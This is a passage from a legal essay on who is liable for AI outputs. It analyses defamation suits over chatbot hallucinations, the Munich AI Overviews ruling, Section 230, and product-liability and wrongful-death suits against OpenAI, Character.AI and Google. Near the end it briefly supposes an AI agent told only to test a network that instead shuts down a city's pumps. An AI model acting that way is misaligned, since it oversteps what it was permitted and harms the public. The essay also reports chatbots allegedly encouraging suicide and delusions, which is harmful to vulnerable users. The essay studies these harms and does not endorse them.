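Riehl had good reason to doubt the accusation, because he sat on the foundation's board and knew that ChatGPT sometimes invented things. He established within 90 minutes that it was false, according to law professor Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. Riehl never published the accusation, the ABA Journal reports, but Walters still sued OpenAI in Georgia.

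OpenAI first asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing among other things that ChatGPT's output does not amount to publication. The court denied the motion without explanation, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, a law firm's survey of such cases. The publication argument came closest to the question of who is speaking, but the court left later judges no reasoning on it to follow or reject.

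On 19 May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment on three independent grounds. The first was that ChatGPT's output was not defamatory. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that under Georgia law, a statement can be defamatory only if a reader could reasonably take it as describing actual facts. Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not, because OpenAI had repeatedly warned him that outputs might be wrong and ChatGPT had told him that it could not open the document. She added that the output carried no defamatory meaning because Riehl did not believe it.

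Cason relied on more than OpenAI's warnings, though the law firm Benesch reads this part of the ruling as resting on them. Riehl had also watched ChatGPT fail to open the link, and he knew from experience that it could produce fiction. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a local builder is honest has only the warning under the chat window to go on. If such warnings were enough, they would defeat nearly every claim of this kind, and Goldman remarks that such lawsuits would then be moot. A company that promotes its chatbot as a source of answers may also find it awkward to argue that no reasonable person believes them.

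The second ground was fault. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT knowing it would make things up. Cason replied that this theory would impose strict liability, because a developer would have to pay for every false output no matter how much care it took. Walters had no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently. He also failed to rebut OpenAI's expert, who called the company's efforts to prevent such errors industry-leading.

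A better-prepared plaintiff might have built a stronger case on these facts. ChatGPT had told Riehl that it could not read the document, so an expert could have asked why OpenAI had not trained it to stop there. According to Goldman, another difficulty is that a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard by which a court judges it.

Cason treated Walters as a public figure, so he also had to prove actual malice. According to AEI, she found no evidence that OpenAI's staff could have known this particular answer was likely to be wrong. On the third ground, damages, Walters admitted that he had suffered none, and he could not get punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction.

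In comparing OpenAI with "a reasonable publisher," Cason seems to assume that the company had published something. But OpenAI won on other grounds, so she did not have to decide whether it had. Her ruling as a trial judge would not have bound other courts anyway.

AEI, a conservative think tank, welcomes the outcome because it gives developers a reason to warn users and reduce errors, and gives journalists a reason to check what a chatbot tells them. A newspaper that printed ChatGPT's accusation without checking could itself be liable. This arrangement works best when a professional reviews the output before the public sees it. It gives little protection to a business whose customers read a false output directly and go elsewhere.

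### Twenty-two accusations and a concession

The activist and filmmaker Robby Starbuck got further in Delaware. Judge Adams's opinion in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026) sets out his allegations, which the court had to accept as true at that stage. In December 2023 Starbuck learned that Google's chatbot Bard was falsely linking him to a white supremacist and would argue for his execution if asked. He complained on the social network X, tagging Google and its chief executive. An employee contacted him and tried to help, but in February 2024 she told him that she had not succeeded and had resigned. Google merged Bard into Gemini that month.

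Starbuck then wrote to Google on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and its legal department received both letters. The suit concerns 22 later outputs from Google's AI tools, dated between 14 August and 17 October. According to the complaint, these falsely stated that he had a criminal record, had committed sexual assaults and had shot a man in the leg. Four of the 22 placed him at the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and two mentioned an ex-wife who does not exist. Google does not argue that any of these statements are true.

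Starbuck had also obtained statements from the AI that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people with whom Google's executives disagree politically. Google objected that Starbuck could not argue that the AI habitually produced false statements and then rely on its statements as evidence. The objection is strong because chatbots often agree with whatever a user's questions imply and usually have no way to count their users.

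Judge Adams nevertheless denied Google's motion to dismiss on 24 July 2026. In Delaware, a claim survives such a motion if the plaintiff could conceivably win, which is an easier test to meet than the federal one of plausibility. The judge found it possible that the AI had described its own design correctly, "sensational as that theory may be", and left the matter to discovery, when each side must hand over evidence. Calvert (2026) also noted the theory in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, whose subtitle is about what happens when a chatbot "rats out its maker".

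Google relied heavily on Walters, without success. Judge Adams pointed out that Cason had ruled after discovery, with evidence about what Riehl saw and thought, whereas Starbuck's case had no evidence yet. Delaware law does not require proof that a reader believed the statement. Google's disclaimers did not appear in the complaint, and the judge refused to assume which users had seen which warnings. Starbuck also alleged that Google had designed its AI to defame him and had ignored his letters, while Walters had argued only that OpenAI knew its product could make mistakes. Walters, the leading American precedent on chatbot defamation, therefore had almost no influence on the next court where a defendant invoked it, although it may matter more once the court has evidence in Starbuck's case.

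In the Delaware ruling, Judge Adams decided that Starbuck had alleged enough about readers, fault and harm for the case to go on, not that Google is responsible for what its chatbot says. According to footnote 60 of the opinion, Google assumed for the purposes of its motion that an AI output "can be defamatory", and the judge analysed the issues as the parties had presented them, "without casting any position on the viability of Starbuck's claims". Whether a defamation claim can rest on a model's output at all remains open, and Google can still contest it later.

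Starbuck may never get a ruling on that question either. His earlier suit over AI-generated falsehoods, against Meta, ended in a settlement.

### Google's own words in Munich

In January 2026, people who typed the name of a Munich publisher's online shop into Google could see a suggestion to add the German word for "scam". If they accepted it, an AI Overview appeared, a summary that Google's AI writes from search results. The summary opened with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. It then listed the features of the alleged scam and advised readers what to do about it. The AI had confused the publisher with unrelated companies, and the source it cited was a law firm's warning about someone else.

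The publisher and a subsidiary applied for an interim injunction, and the Munich Regional Court I granted most of what they asked for on 28 May (LG München I (2026), case 26 O 869/26). The same court had held OpenAI responsible for song lyrics six months earlier.

German law lets a person whose rights are being violated demand that the violator stop, even if the violator is not at fault. A direct violator causes the harm by its own conduct, while an indirect violator contributes to it, for instance by making use of an independent third party's actions. The distinction resembles the one between direct and secondary liability. It mattered in this case because Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, treats search engines as indirect violators, which need to act only after someone has alerted them to an obvious violation. Google argued that its AI Overviews deserved the same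 treatment because they merely passed on other people's information.

The Munich court held that Google was a direct violator because the overviews were Google's own statements. The AI had evaluated the search results and presented them in its own words, under headings that none of the linked pages used. The overviews also contained claims that appeared on none of those pages, such as the connection with the other companies. The court attributed the overviews to Google because Google had introduced the AI, offered it to users, and alone had influence over the algorithms.

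This last reason could apply to almost any chatbot whose developer also offers it to the public. It is harder to apply when one company develops the AI and another offers it, as in the earlier example of a neighbourhood guide that runs on a rented model. The guide's operator offers the AI to users, but the developer controls most of what goes on inside it. The judgment does not settle whether offering the AI or controlling it would matter more.

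In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice was lenient towards search engines because nobody could use the internet sensibly without them and they cannot easily check what strangers have written. The Munich judges thought neither reason applied to AI Overviews, because people can find things without a summary and Google can compare a summary with its source pages without contacting anyone. They also distinguished a 2013 decision on Google's automatic search suggestions, because the overview answered a question rather than just completing one.

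Google's lawyers argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected this, noting that German law already holds newspapers liable for a false front page even if the article inside corrects it, since many people read only the front page. An overview is complete in itself, and this one gave no hint that it might be unreliable. The judges added that the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it if everyone had to check all the links. The reasoning in Walters was close to the opposite, but Riehl, the reader in that case, had several specific reasons to doubt what he read, while the typical searcher has none.

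The judges also worried that the victims might have nobody to sue. The publisher could not sue the linked websites, because they had never made the accusation. If Google only had to act on obvious violations, a false statement that took some work to disprove could stay online with no one responsible for it. In the shopkeeper example, nobody would count as the speaker and the shopkeeper would bear the loss. The Munich court treated that outcome as a reason to attribute the statement to Google.

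The ruling is less clear than the headlines suggested about when Google must check a particular statement. The court thought this duty might arise only once somebody has complained about the statement. It did not have to decide, because the publisher had complained on 2 February, by email and through Google's online form, and a similar overview was still appearing on 10 February. Later versions of the overview expressly told readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

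The court refused two of the publisher's ten requests, one of them because the words appeared in neither overview and were at most an opinion that readers might form from them. The order forbids Google to repeat the remaining statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, but it does not award damages. Damages in German law would normally require fault, so the judgment does not show what Google would owe for a false statement that nobody had reported.

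The different remedies also help explain why the German court decided who had made the statement, while the American courts avoided the question. An American plaintiff who wants money has to prove fault, and a weak case on fault can fail before anyone decides whose statement it was. The Munich publisher wanted Google to stop, and fault was irrelevant to that, so the argument was largely about whose statement it was.

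When the court weighed the publisher's reputation against Google's freedom of expression, it gave Google's side little weight. The judges reasoned that an opinion an algorithm generates is not a conviction anyone holds, and that the overviews were mainly a commercial service. So although Google is responsible for the statement as its own, it gets little of the protection that people have for their own opinions. These positions are consistent because a company can be responsible for a statement that nobody there believes. American courts may well decide differently on whether such output is protected speech.

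Google announced on 12 June that it would appeal (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling*, Reuters). Connor reported for the German broadcaster DW that the judgment was not yet final. A higher court could agree that the overviews are Google's own statements and still hold that the company's duties begin only when it receives a complaint.

### Does Section 230 cover a chatbot?

American internet companies usually have a defence that could resolve a case without a ruling on fault. Section 230, a 1996 federal statute, bars anyone from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". If a rival posts a lie about a restaurant on a review site, the restaurant can sue the rival but not the site.

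The immunity does not cover content that the service creates. The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so the court has to decide where the false statement came from, much as the Munich judges did. If a model invented the accusation, it is hard to see who "another" provider could be. A company would have a better argument if its AI repeated a false sentence word for word from a website, or if a user typed in a false accusation and asked only for better grammar.

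AI summaries fall between ordinary search results and a chatbot's own statements. James Keene, an author and television producer, is suing Google in federal court in Illinois over AI Overviews that described him as serving a life sentence. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that one overview cited Wikipedia, but according to the complaint, the Wikipedia article did not contain the claim. If Keene is right, Google cannot easily attribute the error to Wikipedia. If the article had contained the claim, the overview would have looked more like an ordinary search result, although the AI would still have chosen the words.

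Neither Walters nor Starbuck answers the question. None of Cason's three grounds concerned Section 230, and Google's motion in Delaware relied instead on damages, publication and actual malice. At a 2023 Supreme Court hearing about YouTube's recommendations, Justice Gorsuch suggested that the immunity would not protect AI-generated text, but his remark is not binding. In Europe, the Digital Services Act gives a similar protection to companies that merely store other people's content. LG München I held that Google could not use this protection for its overviews because it was doing more than hosting.

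If an American court instead applied Section 230 to model output, the company would be immune even after a victim had complained. Courts have generally held that a service keeps its immunity even after being told about a defamatory post. The victim of a post can still sue the person who wrote it, but the victim of an invented output would have nobody to sue unless a user had repeated it.

### When no employee knew

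Actual malice depends on what people know, and the Supreme Court designed it for publishers with human editors. In New York Times v. Sullivan, the 1964 case that created the rule, the Times had printed an advertisement with errors that articles in its own files would have exposed. The Court held that the files did not prove the Times knew about the errors. A plaintiff suing an organisation had to show that the people responsible for the publication had the required state of mind, or in the Court's phrase, that it was "brought home" to them.

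A language model fits this rule badly. Its training data may well include accurate articles about the person it defames, but like the files at the Times, those articles do not show that any employee knew a particular output was false. In most cases no employee knew the output existed. Cason's ruling shows how a claim fails as a result. General awareness that a model makes errors was not enough for her, and the company could not know about a specific error before the model made it. Under this approach, a public figure would nearly always lose a case about a model's first false statement, even if a human editor who printed the same words would have been reckless.

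Judge Adams accepted for now that some traditional signs of malice could count against Google, including the allegation that its AI had made up sources. This seems doubtful. A reporter who invents a source knows that the story has no basis, so the invention is good evidence of malice. Sources made up by an AI may be good evidence of bad product design, but they reveal very little about what anybody at Google believed.

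Complaints from victims can supply the missing knowledge. Once somebody has written to the company that a particular accusation is false, an employee may know about it, and a decision to do nothing begins to resemble a newspaper's refusal to correct a story. Starbuck's letters mattered in Delaware because Judge Adams thought they might have reached the people who police the AI's outputs, and that those people might have done nothing. Google replied that its legal department was not responsible for what the AI produces. The judge would not assume that, partly because courts have said so little about how the "brought home" rule applies to an AI, and partly because managing such a system is a team effort.

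Starbuck will eventually have to prove who those people were and what they knew, and his two letters may not be enough. Both predate all 22 outputs, and the judge had not seen their contents. A letter complaining that Gemini places someone at the Capitol riot would help to show knowledge if Gemini repeated the claim a week later, but much less so if Gemini produced a new story involving a handgun. A newspaper's false article stays the same until somebody corrects it, whereas a model can produce a slightly different accusation each time. Courts will therefore have to decide how similar a new accusation must be for the earlier complaint to count.

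Courts will also have to decide what a company should do after someone reports that its chatbot is making false statements about them. Google argued that Starbuck should have explained how it could have fixed the problem, but Judge Adams found no authority requiring a plaintiff to include that in a legal complaint. Blocking every answer about Starbuck would stop the falsehoods, but it would also let anyone with a good lawyer stop chatbots from answering questions about them, including people the public ought to know about. A filter for one accusation would block less, but the model could more easily repeat the accusation in wording the filter misses.

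The rule may give companies a reason to keep complaints away from the engineers who could act on them. The US Supreme Court's holding that purposefully avoiding the truth can amount to actual malice partly addresses this risk. A company that routed every complaint to an unread inbox might be found to have purposefully avoided the truth, but one with a slow and overworked complaints department probably would not.

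Keene's case may test some of this. In September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin let part of it proceed, and Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October. According to Bot Mutiny, he alleges that false overviews kept appearing until at least late September, long after he told Google they were wrong. If he can prove it, Google will find it harder to argue that nobody knew the overviews were false.

A rule that depends on complaints suits defamation reasonably well, because the same falsehood can reappear for months and the company has time to stop it. The rule would help little if a model's first dangerous answer led to a mass poisoning, because the harm would be done before anyone could complain. But the victims of a poisoning would not normally need to prove actual malice, because they could sue for negligence.

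Private plaintiffs in defamation cases can usually rely on negligence too, so a small business may be better placed than a celebrity to get a ruling on attribution. Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, noticed in late 2024 that customers were cancelling contracts. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, former customers said they had read in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The government had never sued it. Wolf River sued Google in March 2025, and there appears to be no ruling yet on whether Google made the statement.

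Most of the facts that defeated Walters's claim are absent from Wolf River's case. Wolf River says its customers believed what they read and cancelled contracts, which is a measurable loss. If the court treats Wolf River as a private plaintiff, the company will not have to prove what anyone at Google knew. Google could still argue that it took reasonable care, which would again let a court avoid deciding who spoke. Its other main defences would be that the statement was not its own and that Section 230 protects it, and a judge could hardly rule on either without deciding where the false statement came from.

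## Is an AI model a product, a service or speech?

When someone dies after long conversations with a chatbot, the family's lawyers can sue the company for supplying a badly designed product, as they would sue the maker of a car with faulty brakes. This may let them avoid the question of whose words the chatbot produced. AI companies usually reply that a chatbot is a service, and that its answers are speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects.

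Whether an AI model is a product or a service determines which liability rules a plaintiff can use. The law firm Epstein Becker Green explains that a court examines the model itself in a products case, and the conduct of the people who built and ran it in a services case. Speech, by contrast, is a defence that a company can raise against either kind of claim.

| | Product | Service | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
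| Who can sue? | People whom the defect injures, often including bystanders | People to whom the provider owed a duty of care, often its clients | Nobody gains a claim from this label |
| What must they prove? | A defect in the design, the manufacture or the warnings, and that it caused the injury | Carelessness, often by the standards of a profession, and that it caused the injury | The company argues that the law protects the output |
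| How can the company respond? | It sold no product, the design was reasonable, or the user knew the risk | It owed no duty, or it took reasonable care | If it succeeds, it may defeat product and negligence claims alike |

Many plaintiffs claim both strict product liability and negligence in the same complaint. The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that OpenAI has described ChatGPT in court filings as a "software based service", and says this description would be "dispositive" if a court accepted it. "Dispositive" is probably too strong, because OpenAI would escape strict liability but still face the negligence claims. The speech defence is more dangerous for plaintiffs because it could defeat the negligence claims too.

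### What the Garcia judge decided

The first ruling on these labels came in Megan Garcia's suit over her son's death, against Google, Character Technologies (the company behind Character.AI) and its two founders. In her *Order* (2025) for the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, Judge Anne Conway dismissed the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress and let the others go ahead. She had to treat Garcia's allegations as true at that stage.

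Courts have generally refused to count ideas and words as products, which puts them outside strict liability. One court rejected a claim that a video game was a defective product for inspiring a player to stab the plaintiff's son. But a Florida trial judge accepted that Lyft's app was a product when a pedestrian claimed that it had distracted the driver who hit her. Her claim concerned how the app worked, not any idea it expressed.

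Conway divided Garcia's allegations in the same way. Some concerned what the characters said, including sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. Others concerned the app's design. Garcia alleged that the company did not check users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent content, and programmed the characters to imitate human habits such as stuttering. Conway held that Character.AI was a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

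That line is hard to draw for a chatbot because some of its design features, such as a character's stutter, consist of words that the model writes. Conway linked the words to the design by reasoning that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". A plaintiff could use this reasoning to turn almost any complaint about an answer into a complaint about design, by alleging that the company should have built a filter to block the answer. In the earlier example of the poisoned water supply, the missing safeguard could be a design defect even though the instructions would be ideas.

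Conway's ruling on negligence may matter more in a large disaster. People ordinarily have no duty to prevent someone else's suicide unless they have taken custody of that person, and Garcia accepted that the defendants had no physical custody of her son. But Florida law also imposes a duty on people whose activity creates a "generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others" that they are in a position to control. Conway found that Garcia had alleged enough to show that releasing Character.AI to the public created such a risk. This duty does not depend on whether the app is a product or whose words it produces, and it covers people who are not customers.

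Google had neither made nor distributed the app, so Garcia needed a different theory to hold it liable. One was that Google had supplied a component. A component supplier is liable if its part is defective and causes the harm, or if it plays a substantial role in fitting the part into a product that becomes defective as a result. Conway said that Garcia could not succeed merely by showing that the app used technology similar to what Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that Google had built the underlying model and later provided computing services that the app could not exist without.

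Garcia also claimed that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies, which requires actual knowledge of the wrong and substantial help with it. To show knowledge, she cited internal Google research into the dangers of LaMDA, a chatbot model that Character Technologies' founders had worked on at Google and that Google had declined to release. She cited the computing services as the substantial help. Google said it was only an investor and service provider. In 2023 the Supreme Court had held that Twitter did not aid Islamic State by offering it the same service as everybody else. Conway distinguished that case because Google had allegedly adapted its services to Character Technologies' needs.

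A developer that helps a hospital fit a model into its systems looks much like Google in Garcia's complaint. A developer that rents the same model to any paying customer is closer to Twitter, although it could still be liable for a defective component. Unfortunately, this could give developers a reason to avoid working closely with the customers who most need help with safety.

Conway treated Character.AI's app as a product for some purposes and postponed the First Amendment question. Her decision was narrower than the announcement by Tech Justice Law, which represented Garcia, that Character.AI's language model is a product and that the First Amendment does not protect such chatbots from liability. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed either part of her order.

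### Are a chatbot's words protected speech?

Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment barred Garcia's entire suit. It compared the suit with earlier ones over music, films, television and video games, which courts had dismissed (quoted in the slides *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability*, 2026). Because a chatbot has no constitutional rights of its own, the company relied on its users' right to receive the chatbot's output. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, much as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller assert the rights of the young men it could not legally serve.

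She was nevertheless "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech at that stage. The company had compared its characters to those in video games but, she thought, had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech". She drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Barrett asked whether any human makes an expressive choice when a social media company tells an AI to remove "hateful" posts and leaves it to decide which posts qualify.

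Barrett's question does not fit Garcia very well, because it concerns whether a platform is expressing itself, whereas Character Technologies was defending its users' right to read. Conway herself quoted Justice Scalia's remark that the First Amendment is written in terms of "speech", not speakers. A reader could have a right to read a novel written entirely by a machine, even if it expressed nobody's opinion.

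In its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, the free speech group FIRE calls Conway's treatment of the issue "cursory". Its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal*, filed in June 2025, supported the defendants' attempt to appeal the point early. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* describes the ruling as a "punt", which seems fair.

A company that wins on this point could still face some suits, because American law leaves some speech unprotected, including defamation and incitement to imminent violence. In 1997 a federal appeals court let the families of three murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended criminals to use the book, and an AI company is unlikely to concede that about its model. A developer whose model had explained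 how to make a weapon would therefore have a reasonable argument that the First Amendment protects it, at least until an appeals court rules otherwise.

### Twelve suits against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. Courthouse News described it as the first known wrongful death suit against the company. The Raines allege that ChatGPT encouraged Adam's suicidal thoughts over several months while "functioning exactly as designed". Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges a design defect and a failure to warn, and pleads each under both strict liability and negligence. If a judge decides that ChatGPT is a service, the Raines can still pursue their negligence claims.

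In a design case, the plaintiff has a stronger claim if they can show that the company could have built something safer. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the Raines allege that OpenAI already had technology that blocks users who seek copyrighted material, and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If so, precautions a developer takes because of copyright suits could become evidence against it in suits over deaths. OpenAI might answer that a suicidal teenager is harder to recognise than a famous song.

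OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. According to *Can a Company Be Liable for Wrongful Death*, a law firm's summary, OpenAI says that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had shown significant risk factors before he used it. The referrals could help either side, because they are evidence both that OpenAI had built in safeguards and that its system repeatedly detected a boy in danger and kept talking to him.

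On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court put the Raines' suit and eleven others under common management in his *Order Re: Petition for Coordination*. OpenAI supported this and the Raines opposed it. The plaintiffs who requested it blame ChatGPT features such as a memory that stores intimate details, a humanlike manner, and a tendency to agree with whatever the user says. In their motion, they cited the "paucity of appellate authority" on chatbots and the risk of inconsistent rulings from different judges. Reason's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* counts five wrongful death claims among the eight suits discussed in the motion, two of them over the deaths of minors.

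Some of these plaintiffs also invoke California's criminal law against assisting suicide. A court can find a product defective without deciding whose words it produced, but only a person or a company can assist a suicide. The plaintiffs would therefore have to show either that ChatGPT's encouragement counts as OpenAI's own act, or that people at OpenAI assisted the suicide by releasing the model. Garcia had a similar claim under a Florida statute against intentionally simulating sexual activity online in front of a child. Conway let it proceed because neither side had properly argued whether the conversations qualified. She did not discuss how a company could intentionally simulate sexual activity through a chatbot.

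The coordinated suits have apparently not yet gone to trial or produced a ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product. Murphy's order paused all challenges to the complaints until a coordinating judge took over. California's Judicial Council has since placed the proceeding in San Francisco, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits against OpenAI on 16 October, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.

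### When the victim was not the user

First County Bank v. OpenAI, one of the twelve suits, concerns the death of someone who had not been using the chatbot. Suzanne Adams, 83, lived in Connecticut with her son Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker. In August 2025 he killed her and then himself. Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025) reported for the Associated Press that Adams's heirs allege ChatGPT intensified his "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at his mother. The heirs are also suing Microsoft, OpenAI's business partner. According to the complaint, Courthouse News reports, Soelberg told ChatGPT that his mother and her friend had tried to poison him through his car's vents, and it replied that this was part of a coordinated assassination attempt. The bank, which represents Adams's estate, claims that ChatGPT had a design defect.

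Like Adams, most victims of a catastrophe would not have chosen to use the model, agreed to its terms of service or seen its warnings. Strict products liability suits them well because it often protects bystanders. In a 1976 case that Conway cites, which involved a tractor manufacturer, Florida's supreme court extended strict liability to foreseeable bystanders. A negligence claim is harder for such a victim to win, because the developer can argue that it owed a stranger no duty and that the user's crime, rather than the model, caused the death.

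Soelberg's own estate is suing OpenAI in federal court over his suicide. OpenAI asked the court to pause or dismiss that suit because it overlapped with the state case, but Chief Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026. The state case concerns the killing of Adams, while the federal case concerns her son's death (Daily Journal, 2026). Seeborg did not rule on whether OpenAI owed anybody a duty, but his decision means that two courts may now consider much the same conversations and could disagree about whether ChatGPT was defective.

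Suits over mass shootings are closer still to a catastrophe. The family of a man killed at Florida State University in April 2025 filed a federal complaint against OpenAI with eight claims, including negligent entrustment, which means giving something dangerous to a person who is likely to misuse it, such as a car to a drunk driver. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's response that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped him. The victim's widow replies that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. DeBois (2026) reported in October, in *Victim of FSU mass shooting sues ChatGPT for role in crime*, that a woman injured in the shooting has brought a separate suit. Rinkerman (2026)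 notes that Florida's attorney general has also sued OpenAI and opened a criminal investigation of the company.

OpenAI's point about this gunman may not defeat a duty under Florida law. Conway's approach to duty depends on whether the defendant created a general risk, and a company with hundreds of millions of users can foresee that a few of them will plan violence, even if it can't tell which ones. What OpenAI could have known about this gunman seems more relevant to whether its failures caused the deaths. But Conway was considering a risk to a user, and courts have traditionally been reluctant to blame a supplier for somebody else's deliberate crime. If a judge dismissed the suit because OpenAI owed the victims no duty, developers could cite that ruling as precedent after any later attack in which a user had a model's help.

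Other plaintiffs are raising the same issue on a smaller scale. One suit alleges that ChatGPT gave a North Carolina woman a "personalized plan" for murdering her husband, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*. In another, a woman says her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to harass her. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI in April to keep the man's account suspended until a further hearing in May. The emergency order shows a judge making OpenAI protect a third party from an identified user, but it doesn't establish a general duty to third parties.

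Lawyers for shooting victims may also obtain evidence before any court rules on whether an AI developer owes those victims a duty. In suits over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, a federal judge has ordered the release of key ChatGPT transcripts that OpenAI wanted to keep secret, according to Refusenik's *Federal Judge Forces OpenAI to Reveal Massacre Chatbot Records* (2026). None of the suits over violence to third parties appears to have produced a ruling on that duty.

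### ChatGPT as an unlicensed lawyer

Nippon Life Insurance Company of America is suing OpenAI on the theory that ChatGPT provided a service. Its complaint, filed in federal court in Illinois on 4 March 2026, concerns someone who used ChatGPT to conduct a lawsuit without a lawyer. The insurer alleges that ChatGPT interfered with a contract, abused the legal process and practised law without a licence, according to Epstein Becker Green. K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) reports that the insurer wants to recover what it spent dealing with meritless filings, at least one of which cited a case that does not exist. The complaint says that ChatGPT can pass the bar exam but has no licence to practise law anywhere in the United States.

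Nippon Life had a good reason not to rely on products liability, which generally doesn't cover purely financial losses. But its theory requires identifying who practised law without a licence, and since ChatGPT is not a legal person, it would have to be OpenAI. OpenAI could argue that the user was using a tool to represent themselves, which is legal. This is close to Quizlet's successful argument that its students made the copies, although a chatbot that drafts a legal argument contributes far more than one that summarises an uploaded page.

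Parents have tried the same theory in a suit over their daughter's death. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that they allege ChatGPT was effectively practising medicine when it designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication. A judge who agreed could hold OpenAI to a demanding standard of care, something like a doctor's. But that would do little for victims of a catastrophe, because professionals owe their duties mainly to clients and patients, and the people who drank the poisoned water would be neither.

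### Software under the EU's new directive

The European Union has settled part of this question by legislation. Its revised Product Liability Directive defines software as a product, which K&L Gates notes includes AI systems. The directive applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Strict liability under the directive extends along the supply chain and covers a company that substantially modifies someone else's AI system. A deployer that retrains a rented model could therefore be liable as if it were the manufacturer.

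Several provisions would help the victims of a catastrophe. Victims would have to prove a defect but not carelessness. If technical complexity made the defect excessively difficult to prove, a court could presume it once they had shown that it was likely. A company remains fully liable to the victim when a third party's act contributed to the damage, so a developer could not owe less by blaming the extremist. The developer could avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the member state has removed that defence. The defence might be a serious obstacle for victims when the model is of a new kind.

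The directive keeps the distinction that troubled Conway. According to its preamble, information is not a product, so the rules do not cover the content of an e-book. If a model gives a patient wrong advice about a drug dose, a European court will have to decide whether the patient is complaining about information or about malfunctioning software. The rules also exclude free, open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity.

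The directive does not bind American courts, but K&L Gates expects plaintiffs to cite it as a persuasive reference, especially when a company sells the same AI product in both markets. The firm also mentions a US Senate bill that would treat certain AI systems as products.

### Is "product" the right label?

The best argument for treating an AI model as a product is that products liability was made for standardised things that companies sell to millions of strangers. K&L Gates makes this point and adds that plaintiffs can use products liability against several companies in the supply chain. A court could then examine what the company had sold without deciding whether the developer, the user or nobody had spoken.

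Juries can apply the approach to software, at least on social media. On 25 March 2026 a California jury found for a 20-year-old woman who blamed features such as endless scrolling and autoplay for her addiction and depression. Meta had argued that the First Amendment protected its decisions about what to show users. According to Epstein Becker Green, Judge Carolyn Kuhl let the jury treat those design choices as the company's own conduct, separate from the content that users had posted. That separation is harder to make with a chatbot, because the company's model writes the text and no third party's content is involved. This should help plaintiffs who face a Section 230 defence, but it also makes it harder to show that they are suing over design rather than words.

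Goldman, who finds the trend worrying, suggests in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early successes like Garcia's may give plaintiffs false hope, or else that their lawyers could "overrun and extinguish the AI industry". The second outcome seems unlikely on the present record, since plaintiffs have won little more than permission to continue their cases.

A more practical objection is that a design defect may be hard to prove. Plaintiffs in design cases often have to identify a safer alternative, and the National Law Review notes that developers may be unable to trace a particular output to any identifiable piece of programming. This is less of a problem when the complaint is about a missing age check than when it is about one sentence in a long conversation. Once a jury is weighing the costs of a safer design against its benefits, the case looks a lot like negligence,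 so strict liability may help the plaintiff less than its name suggests.

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence is a better foundation for liability than products liability. Foundation models, the general-purpose models behind most chatbots, have a very wide range of uses, and much of their benefit goes to people who are not customers. He thinks negligence can account for this more easily, because products liability focuses on consumers' interests and does not fit some ways of developing and releasing a model. He would still borrow one idea from products law. If a model behaves much as a human would in committing a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly fails to perform as safely as people legitimately expect, he would let the victim reach a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless.

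This would help the victims in the example of the AI agent that shuts down a city's pumps when told only to test the network, because they would not have to find the engineer's mistake among the model's billions of numbers. It would probably do less for the victims of the poisoned water, because a model that answers an extremist's question has arguably not malfunctioned. Those victims would have to show that a careful developer would have trained the model to refuse.

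## Who acts when an AI agent does something on its own?

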